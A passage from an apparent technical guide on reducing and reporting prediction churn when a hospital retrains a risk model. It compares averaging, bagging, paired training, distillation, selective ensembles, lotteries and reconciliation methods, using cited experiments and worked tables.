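| A simpler model, more data | How strongly scores depend on particular records |

### How far averaging can go

Suppose a patient's scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points between runs. If the hospital trains M models independently and uses their average score, the variance of that average is 3.5²/M, so its standard deviation is 3.5/√M. By the earlier formula, churn near a threshold is proportional to the average gap between a patient's two scores, so it falls by the same factor:

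| Models averaged | Standard deviation (points) | Patients whose decision changes | Cut in churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 500 | |
| 2 | 2.5 | 354 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 224 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 158 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 50 | 90% |

The first few models reduce churn the most. Churn never reaches zero, because some patients' long-run average score is almost exactly at the threshold and slight noise can move them across it.

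*Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* uses the same rule to calculate how many models would guarantee a given level of stability. Its formula requires 320 models to ensure that two averaged scores differ by 10 points or more at most 10% of the time. This assumes the worst case, in which single models' scores jump between 0 and 100%. If those scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the formula would require 47 models.

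### Averaging over seeds

The simplest version is to train the pipeline several times on the same data with different seeds, average each patient's scores, and apply the threshold or ranking to the averages. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues did this with ten networks for emergency admissions. They repeated this ten times, training 100 networks in all, to compare the averaged models with one another. The share of patient pairs that two models ranked in opposite orders fell from 3.4% to 1.0%, close to the 1.1% expected from the √M rule. The AUC stayed at 0.911. The averaged networks also gave steadier lists than logistic regression, which had been steadier than a single network.

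Prastalo and Jablonka found almost no benefit from the same method on eight of nine chemistry datasets. They trained small neural networks on each dataset, using a new bootstrap sample for each run. Two runs differed by an average of 1.3–4.2 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0–21.8% of the test molecules. Averaging five networks that shared a bootstrap sample and differed only in their seeds changed this disagreement by less than one percentage point on the eight datasets and reduced it from 21.8% to 17.2% on the ninth.

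The two results are compatible because averaging removes only the differences among the models being averaged. The Stanford runs all used the same data, so they differed mainly in their seeds. In the chemistry experiment, all five networks in an average trained on the same sample, and the next average used a different sample.

In the earlier crossed design, the seed contributed a variance of 9 to the patient's score and the data contributed 16. If only the seed changes at retraining, averaging ten seeds reduces the standard deviation of that score by 68%, from 3 points to 0.95. If the data change too, averaging reduces the variance from 25 to 16.9, which lowers the standard deviation by only 18%, from 5 points to 4.1.

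An experiment by Adam and colleagues shows the same limit. They trained an old model on face photographs and a new one on the same photographs plus more. The new model got 12.5% of the test cases wrong that the old one had got right. When each model was instead an average of networks trained with different seeds, these new errors fell to 5.5% with seven networks per model and 5.0% with 15. If the seed had been the only cause, going from seven to 15 would have removed another third of them. The new errors that remain probably come mostly from the added data.

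Prastalo and Jablonka also tried two methods that need only one training run. One averages 20 predictions from the same network, each made with different, randomly chosen parts switched off. The other averages the network's weights from successive stages of training. Neither reduced churn consistently, for the same reason.

### Bagging

To bag a model, the hospital draws M bootstrap samples from its records, trains a model on each with a new seed, and averages the scores. The averaged models now differ in both training data and seed. The table shows Prastalo and Jablonka's churn figures for the nine datasets. The last column gives the figures for their own method, which trains two networks together.

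| Dataset | Training cases | Single model | 5 seeds, same sample | Bagging, 2 models | Bagging, 5 models | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILI | 304 | 16.8% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| CYP2D6 | 427 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Pgp | 780 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| BACE | 968 | 16.1% | 15.8% | 13.4% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| TADF | 1,007 | 12.7% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
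| MOF-thermal | 1,251 | 21.8% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| BBB-Martins | 1,300 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| BBBP | 1,305 | 8.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| AMES | 4,658 | 15.2% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Bagging five models cut churn by 40–54% without lowering accuracy. The paper describes these figures as averages over three splits of the data into training and test cases, but they match the appendix results for only one split. Across all three, churn fell by about 35% to 62%, so the conclusion holds. On three other datasets, where the models predicted a quantity instead of a class, the average gap between two runs' predictions fell by 29–32% with two models and 55–58% with five, close to the 29% and 55% expected from the √M rule.

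These results probably overstate how much bagging would help a hospital that retrains on newly collected records. Every bootstrap sample in the experiment came from the same fixed set of molecules, so any two bagged averages would converge to the same value as more models were added. With a new set of data, the average would converge to a different value.

Bagging does not remove the uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. If 20 of 100 similar patients in the hospital's records had an admission, the estimated rate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 points. Bagging that estimate gives 20% again, however many samples the hospital draws, but another 100 patients could easily have given 15% or 25%. Bagging helps more with models that are highly sensitive to small changes in their data, such as decision trees. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) proves a stability guarantee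 for any algorithm with bounded outputs, but the guarantee covers small changes to the data, not an entirely new dataset.

Churn was not evenly spread between classes. On the three most imbalanced datasets, single models disagreed much more often about molecules in the rarer class:

| Dataset | Share in the rarer class | Churn, rarer class | Churn, commoner class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYP2D6 | 30% | 25.1% | 8.2% |
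| BBB-Martins | 22% | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| BBBP | 22% | 15.7% | 6.4% |

The hospital might see the same pattern, since patients who are later admitted are the minority. It should therefore check whether a method also stabilises predictions for these patients, not just the easier predictions for everyone else.

### Training two networks to agree

Prastalo and Jablonka's own method, which they call twin-bootstrap, starts like bagging with two models. It draws two bootstrap samples and trains one network on each, but it trains them at the same time. At every step:

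1. Each network takes a small batch of cases from its own sample.
2. Both networks make predictions for both batches.
3. Each network's weights are adjusted to fit its own outcomes and to bring its predictions closer to the other network's.

The final prediction is the average of the two models' predictions. A setting controls how much agreement counts relative to fitting the outcomes, and at zero the method is ordinary bagging with two models. The researchers tried six values on BACE and chose the largest that kept accuracy within two percentage points of a single model's. This was 300, the highest they tried, and they used it for the other eight datasets.

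Paired training takes about twice as long as training one model, which is also how long bagging two models takes, but its churn was a median of 45% lower than that of the two bagged models. It also had lower churn than bagging five models on six of the nine datasets, with less than half the computing time. These times exclude the trial runs needed to choose the setting.

Average accuracy was 0.7 points lower than a single model's, but on MOF-thermal it fell by 7.1 points, so the low churn there does not count as a success. With the setting tuned for that dataset, accuracy recovered but churn rose to about 12.5%, slightly more than with five bagged models.

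The gains in the top ten were larger. The average Jaccard index between two runs' top-ten lists ranged across datasets from 0.03 to 0.56 with single models, from 0.09 to 0.67 with bagging of five models, and from 0.45 to 0.69 with paired training. On AMES, bagging raised the index from 0.03 to only 0.09, while paired training raised it to 0.49. Two lists share about two of their ten molecules at 0.09 and six or seven at 0.49. The paper does not report how many molecules in the steadier lists were truly active. With single models, 89% of the AMES top ten were truly active, so even the unstable lists were mostly good choices.

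Greater stability can also improve a search. The researchers simulated 20 searches for the molecule with the highest value of some property. In each search, the model chose one molecule at a time and was then retrained with that molecule's measured value. On FreeSolv, the best value found averaged 2.50 with single models, 2.74 with paired training and 3.11 with bagging. On the other two datasets, the averages hardly differed between the three methods.

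The original setting failed badly on other kinds of network. One test used ChemBERTa, a model pretrained on chemical structures written as text. Its accuracy fell by 11–18 points, and churn rose on most of the six datasets. Two other tests show why low churn is not enough:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs, pretrained network | Single model | 87.6% | 11.1% |
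| | Paired, setting 300 | 61.8% | 3.5% |
| | Paired, setting 10 | 87.2% | 5.0% |
| BACE, graph network | Single model | 74.2% | 23.0% |
| | Paired, setting 300 | 58.2% | 7.1% |
| | Paired, setting 10 | 74.7% | 11.1% |
| | Bagging, 5 models | 78.6% | 10.6% |

At a setting of 300, the graph network was barely more accurate than always predicting the more common class, which would be right for about 56% of the molecules. Anyone who compared only churn would have chosen that setting, a mistake that bagging avoids because it has no such setting. Applying the same selection rule again gave a setting of 10 in both tests and for ChemBERTa. At that setting, churn fell by 9–76% and accuracy was close to a single model's.

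### Learning from the old model's predictions

Averaging makes a pipeline more stable in general. Distillation instead keeps a new model close to a particular old one. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, describe the procedure. The team scores every training case with the old model, mixes that score with the actual outcome, and trains the new model on the mixture:

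target = (1 − w) × outcome + w × old score

If w is 0.5 and the old model gave a patient a 30% risk, the target is 65% if the patient was admitted and 15% if not. Jiang and colleagues prove that training on these targets is nearly equivalent to making the new model as accurate as possible while limiting how far its probabilities move from the old ones. A larger w corresponds to a stricter limit.

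They tested distillation by training an old model on 1,000 cases and a new one on those plus another 1,000. For each method, they reported the lowest churn among settings that were at least as accurate as ordinary retraining. On 12 datasets of tabular records, distillation cut churn by 20–96%, with a median of about 39%. The largest cut, from 48% to 2% on a dataset of brain recordings, is little evidence of how well the method works. A model that differs from the old one on only 2% of cases can be at most two percentage points more accurate. Since this model was at least as accurate as the retrained one, the old model must have been no more than two points behind the retrained one, so the extra data had barely helped.

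An alternative that takes less compute is to start training from the old model's weights instead of random ones. This usually reduced churn less, and on most of the image datasets no version of it was as accurate as ordinary retraining.

The main drawback of distillation is slower correction of errors. Suppose a group of patients has a true risk of 40%, but the old model scores them at 10%. In the ideal case, the new model's score will be (1 − w) × 40% + w × 10%. With w at 0.5, the score is 25%, which is above the hospital's threshold of 20%. With w at 0.7, it is 19%, so the patients still get no call. With w at 0.9, it is only 13%, and if each new model is distilled from the last, the group does not cross the threshold until the fourth update, which takes a year at a hospital that retrains quarterly.

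Distillation also preserves the results of chance. Suppose half of all training runs would select a patient, but the old model happened not to. A new model distilled from it will probably leave the patient out again, which makes the decision more consistent over time but no less arbitrary.

### The stabilisation method of Cormier and colleagues

Cormier and colleagues tried to avoid copying the old model's mistakes. They code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and give each training case a new target:

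- if the old model was right: α × old score + (1 − α) × outcome
- if the old model was wrong: ε × outcome

With both settings at 0.5, a "yes" case that the old model scored at +0.4 gets a target of 0.7. If the old model scored it at −0.4, the target is 0.5, which is weaker than the full outcome but still on the "yes" side.

They also proposed preparing the first model for later updates. Before launch, the team trains a chain of about 30 models, each on a random 80% of the data with a few inputs removed, and pulls each model's predictions towards those of its predecessor. The team launches the last model in the chain, retrained on all the data. The idea is that a model stabilised over many small changes to its data and inputs will also change less in a real update.

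Across three datasets and three types of model, the new targets alone cut churn by an average of 25%. Adding the chain, which took 30 extra training runs, raised the average reduction only to 28%. Accuracy was mostly unchanged, but it dropped sharply in a test with α above 0.8.

Jiang and colleagues found that distillation works better than ignoring the old model wherever it was wrong, even though ignoring those mistakes seems safer. Distillation had lower churn on all 24 datasets in their two main tables. Churn tended to rise as they replaced the old scores with actual outcomes for more of the old model's mistakes.

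The likely reason is that a wrong prediction can come from a good score. If a group's true risk is 45% and the old model scores everyone in it at 45%, its prediction at a 50% threshold is "no", which is wrong for 45 patients in 100 even though their scores need no correction. In Jiang and colleagues' version of the rule, α = 0.5 and ε = 1 would raise this group's score to about 57%. Their formula gives no distortion when α and ε add up to 1. They overlook this case, which includes Cormier and colleagues' default values, so the experiments are stronger evidence against the rule than the theory is.

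### Keeping both models

Adam and colleagues combine the old and new models after training, without changing how the new model is trained. Both models score each case, and the system uses the new model's prediction only if the new model is more confident than the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old prediction. In the better version, the new model must also have been more confident on average during training.

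This version had fewer losses than distillation on all 13 datasets tested. On Adult, a census dataset on incomes, 2.8% of cases were losses with ordinary retraining, 1.3% with distillation and 0.7% with the combination. Choosing between two existing predictions cannot create a loss that the new model did not already have.

However, Adam and colleagues found that the rule blocked about as many wins as losses. If it blocked 400 of each in the earlier high-churn update, which had 600 wins and 500 losses, 200 wins and 100 losses would remain. The net gain would still be 100 and churn would fall from 11% to 3%, but 400 patients would keep a wrong prediction that the new model would have corrected.

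The hospital would have to adapt the rule, which uses the model's confidence in the more likely class and so assumes a threshold of 50%. A patient with a score of 22% is above the hospital's threshold, but the rule would use the model's confidence in "no admission". Using the distance from the hospital's threshold might work better, though the study did not test this. Each prediction also takes twice as much computing. The experiments covered only one update, with no change in the population. If the patients change, the rule could keep selecting an old model's confident predictions over those of a better model.

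### Simpler models and more data

A simpler model may avoid much of the problem. In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 training cases, the two-layer network's scores had 1.9 times the spread of the logistic regression's. Ten times as much data cut the spread for both models by a factor of about 3.2 (√10). By the same square-root rule, the network would need about 3.6 times as much data to be as stable as the logistic regression. The simpler model lost no accuracy in this simulation because the outcomes came from a logistic model. At Stanford, though, the emergency network had a precision-recall area of 0.086 and logistic regression had 0.073, so choosing the more stable model would have meant identifying high-risk patients less well.

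Constraining a flexible network may not reduce churn. Prastalo and Jablonka varied the strength of a standard penalty on large weights over a 10,000-fold range and detected no change in churn on three datasets. For decision trees, *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) proposes a measure of how much two trees differ in structure, and a training method meant to keep the structure stable as new data arrive.

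More data reduces churn less reliably than the √10 figure suggests. When Prastalo and Jablonka increased the BACE training set from 200 molecules to 800, churn fell only from 18.2% to 14.9%, whereas the square-root rule would have halved it. With all 968 molecules, churn was 16.1%. More data is still worth having because it can also improve accuracy, but a team should not assume it will solve the instability.

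### What to try first

The hospital should first check whether a simple model performs as well as its current one. If it does, switching to the simple model is usually the easiest solution. If not, the hospital should then measure how much of the churn comes from the seed and how much from the data, since that determines whether averaging over seeds is worthwhile.

| Situation | Try first | Main drawback |
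|---|---|---|
| The seed causes most of the churn | Average 5–10 seeds | 5–10 times the computing |
| The data cause much of it | Bag five models | Less certain to help with newly collected data |
| The hospital can afford to run only two networks | Paired training | Its setting needs retuning for each type of network |
| Staff rely on the current model, and it works well | Distillation, with w chosen on past patients | Slower corrections |
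| The team cannot change how the new model is trained | Keep both models | Blocked corrections and double the computing for each prediction |
| The current model has a known fault, or the patients have changed | Ordinary retraining, with bagging if affordable | More visible changes for staff |

In the last situation, the hospital should not pull the new model towards the old one, because the update is meant to make many of the changes. In the others, it should compare accuracy, calibration, losses and churn on patients the team did not use to choose the settings, and apply the same acceptance rule as for any other update. For methods that stay close to the old model, it should also look separately at groups whose risk has recently changed. Old scores are most likely to be wrong for these patients, and an average over all 10,000 could easily hide the errors.

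## Handling cases whose result depends on the run

Better training methods reduce churn, but some patients will always be close to a threshold or cutoff. Suppose the hospital's model is in use and its saved runs show that about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients could get either answer. The hospital has several options for them:

| Option | What happens to an unsettled patient | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
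| Withhold the prediction | The model gives no answer, so someone or something else must decide | Delay |
| Ask a person | A nurse reads the record and decides | Staff time |
| Gather more information | The patient has a test or answers questions | The price of the test |
| Keep the earlier decision | Nothing changes unless the score moves by a set margin | Slow response to real changes |
| Draw lots | Patients with nearly equal scores get a chance of a place | Some people will object |

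For patients whose true risk is at the threshold, calling and not calling are about equally good. A threshold of 20% treats a missed admission as four times as bad as a needless call. Among 300 patients with a true risk of 20%, calling everyone means 240 needless calls, and calling nobody means 60 missed admissions, which are as bad as 240 needless calls.

The hospital can do better only by finding out more about these 300 patients. Suppose a blood test would show that 100 of them have a risk of 40% and the other 200 have a risk of 10%. Calling only the first group would mean 60 needless calls and 20 missed admissions, which is equivalent to 140 needless calls if each missed admission counts as four. The test saves the equivalent of 100 needless calls, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than a third of a call per patient. A test is unlikely to meet that condition in a phone programme,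 but the equivalent condition for a decision about surgery is quite plausible. Extra information is also worth more when a patient's scores are unstable because the hospital has few similar records, since the true risk could then be far from the threshold.

### Withholding a prediction when runs disagree

Cooper and colleagues add a withholding rule to bagging:

1. Train 101 models, each on its own bootstrap sample.
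2. Calculate the self-consistency of their predictions for the new case.
3. If it reaches a chosen minimum, give the majority prediction. Otherwise, give none.

The paper's minimum self-consistency is 0.75, which is stricter than requiring 75% of the models to agree. Self-consistency is the share of pairs of models that agree, so at least 87 of the 101 models must give the same answer. With random forests, this minimum would leave almost half of the people in the COMPAS test data without a prediction.

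On Old Adult, the census dataset on incomes, single models had an average error rate of 17%. The rule's error rate was 8% on the cases it kept and about 40% on the cases it withheld, so much of the improvement comes from leaving out difficult cases. Given these rates, the rule withheld roughly a quarter of the predictions. If whoever decides those cases is also wrong 40% of the time, the overall error rate returns to about 17%. If they are wrong 25% of the time, it will be 12–13%.

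Cooper and colleagues also tried a version in which each of the 101 votes comes from a bagged model. It withheld fewer predictions, but 14% of the predictions it did make were wrong. Bagging can turn a modest majority among single models into near-unanimity among bagged ones. If 60% of single models predict "yes" for someone, about 98% of independent groups of 101 such models will have a "yes" majority.

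### Testing whether the majority is clear

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use a statistical test instead of a fixed level of agreement. They train several models, count the votes for the two most popular answers, and calculate the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. If that probability is 5% or less, the ensemble gives the more popular answer; otherwise, it gives no answer.

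| Models | Votes needed to pass the 5% test | Votes needed for a self-consistency of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 |
| 101 | 61 | 87 |

Even a unanimous vote of five models fails the test, because a fair coin gives five matching results 6.25% of the time. With more models, a smaller majority is enough, since the test only checks which answer most runs would give. If 70 of 101 models predict "yes", the selective ensemble returns "yes", but Cooper and colleagues' rule withholds the prediction because 43% of pairs of models disagree. The test is suitable if the hospital will use the majority vote of many models. If the hospital will use a single model, it needs the stricter rule, because one run can still differ from a clear majority.

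The test guarantees that, for any case, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving a different answer from the one most runs would give. Black and colleagues tried it on seven datasets. The table shows results for five of them, using models that differed only in their seeds. The last column is calculated from the published figures, which count every withheld case as an error.

| Dataset | Withheld, 10 models | Withheld, 20 models | Accuracy of an ordinary 20-model vote | Accuracy on cases not withheld, 20 models |
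|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan risk) | 29.1% | 16.5% | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| Adult (income) | 4.3% | 2.4% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Taiwanese Credit (card default) | 3.9% | 2.3% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| Warfarin (drug dose) | 5.0% | 3.1% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| Fashion MNIST (photographs of clothes) | 5.9% | 3.6% | 92.0% | 93.6% |

The figures also imply that the ordinary vote was right in only 50–58% of the withheld cases. German Credit had just 800 training cases, which probably explains why so many of its predictions were unstable.

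No two selective ensembles gave contradictory answers for any test case, but they can still differ in which cases they leave unanswered. If 80% of runs predict "yes" for a patient, about 80% of 20-model ensembles will predict "yes" and nearly all the others will give no answer, so retraining can still change what happens to that patient. The low withholding rates also apply only to small changes in training. The researchers varied either the seed or one training record, and a new quarter of hospital data would probably produce more disagreement.

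### Who waits for an answer

A patient without a prediction has to wait for another decision, and some groups may have to wait more often. On Old Adult, the first version of Cooper and colleagues' rule withheld many more predictions for men than for women. Using bagged models reduced the difference in self-consistency between the sexes by more than three-quarters. Cooper and colleagues found such imbalances uncommon, and argue that withholding more predictions for one group is better than giving that group more arbitrary and less accurate ones. Their argument is reasonable if the second decision is prompt and more accurate, but much less so if the cases wait for weeks.

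Groups may also benefit unequally from the predictions that remain. On mortgage data from New York, the version with bagged models reduced the share of positive cases missed from 10.1% to 8.0% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% for others, so the gap between the two groups grew from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

The hospital should therefore compare the share of predictions withheld, waiting times and final decisions between groups. If it selects patients by a threshold, it can avoid the delay by phoning all 1,000 unsettled patients while it reviews their records. This adds about 500 calls, because a single run would have selected about half of these patients. The hospital can't do this if it can make only 200 calls.

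### Choosing which cases a person should review

At ten minutes per record, reviewing 1,000 patients would take a nurse about 167 hours. If the hospital can't afford that, it can start with the cases on which runs disagree most. Prastalo and Jablonka tested this on their nine chemistry datasets by ranking molecules by how often their predicted class changed between runs. With ten runs, the top 30% of molecules accounted for 58–100% of all flips, depending on the dataset. With the original model and one extra run, the top 30% accounted for 48–83%. (A figure caption in the paper gives the higher range for one extra run, but the detailed results show that it requires all ten.)

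The ten-run figures come from ranking molecules and counting flips in the same runs. They show how concentrated the flips were, but not how well the ranking would predict flips in new runs.

In the hospital example, one extra run finds fewer flips because two runs disagree on only about 500 of the 1,000 patients with an even chance of either answer. If the nurses can review 3,000 records, they start with those 500 and choose 2,500 of the other 9,500. Choosing at random would add about 130 unsettled patients, so the review would cover 63% of the flips. Choosing the patients closest to the threshold would probably find more.

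A single model's uncertainty may be nearly as useful as disagreement between runs. The 10% of molecules with the most disagreement included 25–60% of flips, compared with 21–47% for the 10% where one model's prediction was most uncertain. The paper's table lists the first range as the result of one extra run, but on several datasets the result is almost the highest possible, which suggests that it came from all ten runs. It is therefore unclear whether one extra run would do better than the uncertainty score, which needs no extra training.

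Neither ranking will find patients for whom every run makes the same mistake, so the hospital should also review a small random sample of the other records. The nurses need information the model did not have, such as a recent conversation with the patient. If they just reread the same data, their decisions may be inconsistent too.

### Keeping the earlier decision

Another option is to require a margin before reversing a decision. Suppose the hospital uses a margin of 5 percentage points around its threshold of 20%. A patient who already gets calls keeps getting them unless the new score is below 15%, and a patient who doesn't get calls starts getting them only if the new score is 25% or above.

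For a patient whose scores average 20% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the chance of a reversal at the next retraining falls from 50% to 8%. Across the hospital, changed decisions would fall from about 500 to 100 at the first update, and eventually to about 45 per update, assuming runs are independent and patients' risks stay the same.

However, the margin can delay calls when a patient's risk rises. If the average score of a patient who isn't getting calls rises to 23.5%, the chance of starting calls at the next update is 84% without the margin and 33% with it. With the margin, the patient has a 20% chance of having received no calls after four updates. Like distillation, a margin preserves chance results from an earlier run.

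With 200 places, the equivalent rule would let current patients stay while they rank in the top 250 and give the remaining places to the highest-ranked newcomers. A newcomer ranked 180th could miss out while a current patient ranked 240th stays. The rule is easiest to justify when switching does harm, for example if a patient would lose a coach halfway through a six-month course. The hospital can limit the drawbacks by using a smaller margin for joining than for leaving, and by deciding every case afresh once a year.

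### Drawing lots among near-tied patients

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that fairness sometimes requires a lottery. They use the idea of claims discussed earlier, drawing on the philosopher John Broome. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to receiving the kidney. He adds that people with stronger claims should have better chances, but that slightly weaker claims should still count. Jain and colleagues also argue that always choosing the highest scores treats uncertain predictions as certain.

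The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. It could give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival instead of one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cutoff.

Suppose every run selects the same patients for 150 of the hospital's 200 places, and 100 near-tied patients compete for the other 50. Each of the 100 has a 50% chance of a place. With the same 50% risk and benefit as in the earlier comparison of two lists, the 50 calls prevent five admissions whichever patients receive them.

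The 100 patients may not be exactly tied. If half of them have a risk of 55% and the other half 45%, a perfect ranking would prevent 5.5 admissions instead of five. Including the 150 secure patients in the lottery would be harder to defend, because their average risk is 60% and about 30 of them would lose their place to someone with a lower risk.

A new lottery each quarter would spread the calls as independent retraining does, so only about six of the 100 would get no calls all year. Taking turns is better still, because if the 50 who lose the first lottery get the places next quarter, everyone gets calls within two quarters.

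Jain and colleagues tested lotteries on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people. The aim was to help a quarter of them, ideally those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 models, gave places to everyone whom all 11 selected, and drew lots for the remaining places, with each person's chance depending on the share of models that selected them. With random forests, 32% of the places were assigned by lottery, and the share of places that went to the intended people fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. With decision trees, which are less stable, 74% were assigned by lottery, and the share that went to the intended people fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

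Using the share of models that select a patient as their lottery weight mixes need with noise. Suppose the cutoff is 50% and two patients' scores both average 52%. If one patient's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the other's 8 points, about 98% of runs select the first and 60% select the second. The second patient gets a worse chance because their scores vary more between runs, although the estimated need is the same. It would be better to average many runs first and then hold an equal lottery among the patients who are still nearly tied.

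In research by Meyer and colleagues, cited in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, the people concerned often viewed randomisation unfavourably. Schools have nevertheless used lotteries for admissions, and hospitals have used them to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries for criminal justice, where each defendant's case should be decided on its own facts and not in competition with others. For prison risk scores, giving each person the lowest risk that any model assigns avoids choosing at random. In the Catalan study, this rule also had higher accuracy, averaged between people who reoffended and people who did not, than a majority vote or a randomly chosen model.

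A lottery also needs safeguards. The hospital should decide who counts as near-tied before anyone sees the names, let someone outside the team choose the random seed, and keep a record of the result. Otherwise, staff could repeat the draw until a favoured patient wins. Appeals should not lead to another draw. The edge of the lottery group is also a cutoff, so the hospital may want to reduce patients' chances gradually the closer they are to it.

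### Reconciling models that conflict

When two models give a group of patients very different scores, past outcomes can show which is closer to the truth. Reconcile, an algorithm published by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein in 2023, builds on this idea. Suppose an old model gives 600 past patients an average risk of 30%, a new model gives them 10%, and 28% of them were admitted. The algorithm raises the new model's scores for such patients by 18 percentage points. It then looks for another group on which the models differ, and stops when few large differences remain.

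The theory guarantees that each correction lowers the average squared error on the data used, and that large disagreements eventually affect less than a chosen share of cases. With enough data, similar guarantees hold for new cases from the same population. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on 4,517 pairs of models in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. It took between one and seven rounds and nearly always left no large disagreements. But they counted a disagreement only if two scores differed by more than 20 percentage points. Scores of 12% and 30% would count as agreeing, although they lead to different decisions at the hospital's threshold.

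The result also depends on the order in which several models are reconciled, so the method can introduce a new arbitrary choice while removing others. On the Adult data, one order gave a final squared error of 0.146 and another gave 0.155. On COMPAS, ambiguity differed by more than 10 percentage points between some orders.

Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) show in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* that it can also make decisions worse. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and a treatment threshold of 50%. Nobody in group A is ill, and everyone in group B is.

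| | Group A | Group B | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 45% | 35% | Right about A, wrong about B |
| Second model | 55% | 45% | Wrong about both |
| First model after reconciliation | 55% | 45% | Wrong about both |

The first model's average score is 40%, but half of the patients are ill, so the algorithm raises all the model's scores by 10 percentage points. This lowers the squared error, but under the new scores the healthy group is treated and the ill group is not.

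Du and colleagues propose ReDCal, a method that looks for cases where two models recommend different actions and corrects the model whose estimate of the stakes is further from the actual outcomes. It then adjusts the scores within each group that gets the same recommendation, so that the expected loss from each action matches the actual loss. ReDCal guarantees a lower squared error, almost no increase in the loss from decisions, and few remaining cases where the models recommend different actions. In tests on photographs of skin lesions, it reduced the loss from decisions more than Reconcile did.

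The guarantee about actions covers only conflicts in which at least one model's predictions make one option worse than the other by more than a chosen margin. Near the hospital's threshold, the two options may be almost equal under both models' predictions, so these patients can still get conflicting decisions. The method also needs new data that neither model used in training. It reconciles only the two models it is given, so it does not guarantee that the next retrained model's decisions will match theirs.

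Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, extend the approach to 25 models. Their method repeatedly picks the pairs that disagree most and moves the less accurate model of each pair towards both the actual outcomes and the average prediction of all 25. It keeps a correction only if it reduces the error on separate validation data. On four datasets, the method reduced the share of cases on which two models' scores differed by more than 5 points, with reductions of 91–99.8%. Accuracy was between 0.7% lower and 2.6% higher than with simple averaging of the models. No theorem supports these experimental results, and they measure agreement among the corrected models, not between one retraining and the next.

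This method corrects disagreement between models, so it can't help when all 25 underestimate the risk of the same patients. Haghighat and colleagues therefore add a step that compares each prediction with the outcomes of similar cases. On its own, this step lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.5–4.2%, possibly because they used only five similar cases per prediction. Another optional step changes a recorded outcome in the training data when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts it. That can help if the record is wrong, but a hospital should be wary of it. If no model predicted a patient's emergency admission, this step would relabel the patient as not admitted, and the retrained models would be even more likely to miss similar patients.

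## Reporting and auditing instability alongside average performance

Suppose the hospital has retrained its model and is about to publish the results. It trained the model it will use on all its records, with a seed that it fixed beforehand. To measure stability, it then trained the same pipeline on 100 bootstrap samples, each with a new seed. The full report fits on a page (the figures are invented, but match the earlier examples):

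| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model in use | Accuracy 90.2% on 10,000 past patients |
| Average over runs | Accuracy 90.0%, standard deviation 0.16 points, range 89.6–90.4% |
| What changed between runs | Seed and bootstrap sample (same settings, software and machine) |
| Number of runs | 102 started, 100 counted; two failed and predicted "no" for everyone |
| Average churn between runs | 5.0% of current patients (95% interval 4.8–5.2%) |
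| Flip rates | See the next table |
| Overlap of 200-patient call lists | Average Jaccard index 0.60; switching runs replaces about 50 patients |
| Churn by age | 3.0% for the 6,000 patients under 65, 8.0% for the 4,000 aged 65 or over |
| Change from the old model | 260 wins; 240 losses, including 60 newly missed admissions; churn 5.0% |
| Unstable cases | A nurse reads the records of the 1,080 patients with a flip rate above 20% |

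The hospital should report AUC and calibration the same way as accuracy, with an average and a range over runs. The interval for churn comes from resampling both runs and patients. Churn between the old and new models is no higher than churn between retraining runs, so the update changed about as many decisions as retraining alone would.

The flip rates need a table of their own, because churn would also be 5% if all 10,000 patients had a flip rate of 5%, and the nurse would then have no group of unstable patients to review. In this case there is one:

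| Runs out of 100 that gave the less common answer | Flip rate | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0–2% | 7,950 |
| 2–11 | 4–20% | 970 |
| 12–27 | 21–40% | 550 |
| 28–50 | 41–51% | 530 |

More of the older patients have scores near the 20% threshold, which could explain their higher churn. Among patients whose average score is within 5 points of the threshold, the flip rate is 34% for younger patients and 35% for older ones, so the model is about equally noisy for both groups. The report should include these two figures so that readers don't conclude from the 3% and the 8% that the model is noisier for older patients.

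### What "90% ± 0.2" leaves out

A more typical report would give only "accuracy 90% ± 0.2". The 0.2 here is the standard deviation between runs, rounded up from 0.16, but readers often have to guess what such a figure means. The standard error of the average over 100 runs would be 0.02 points, and a 95% interval that allows for the limited number of test patients would be about ±0.6.

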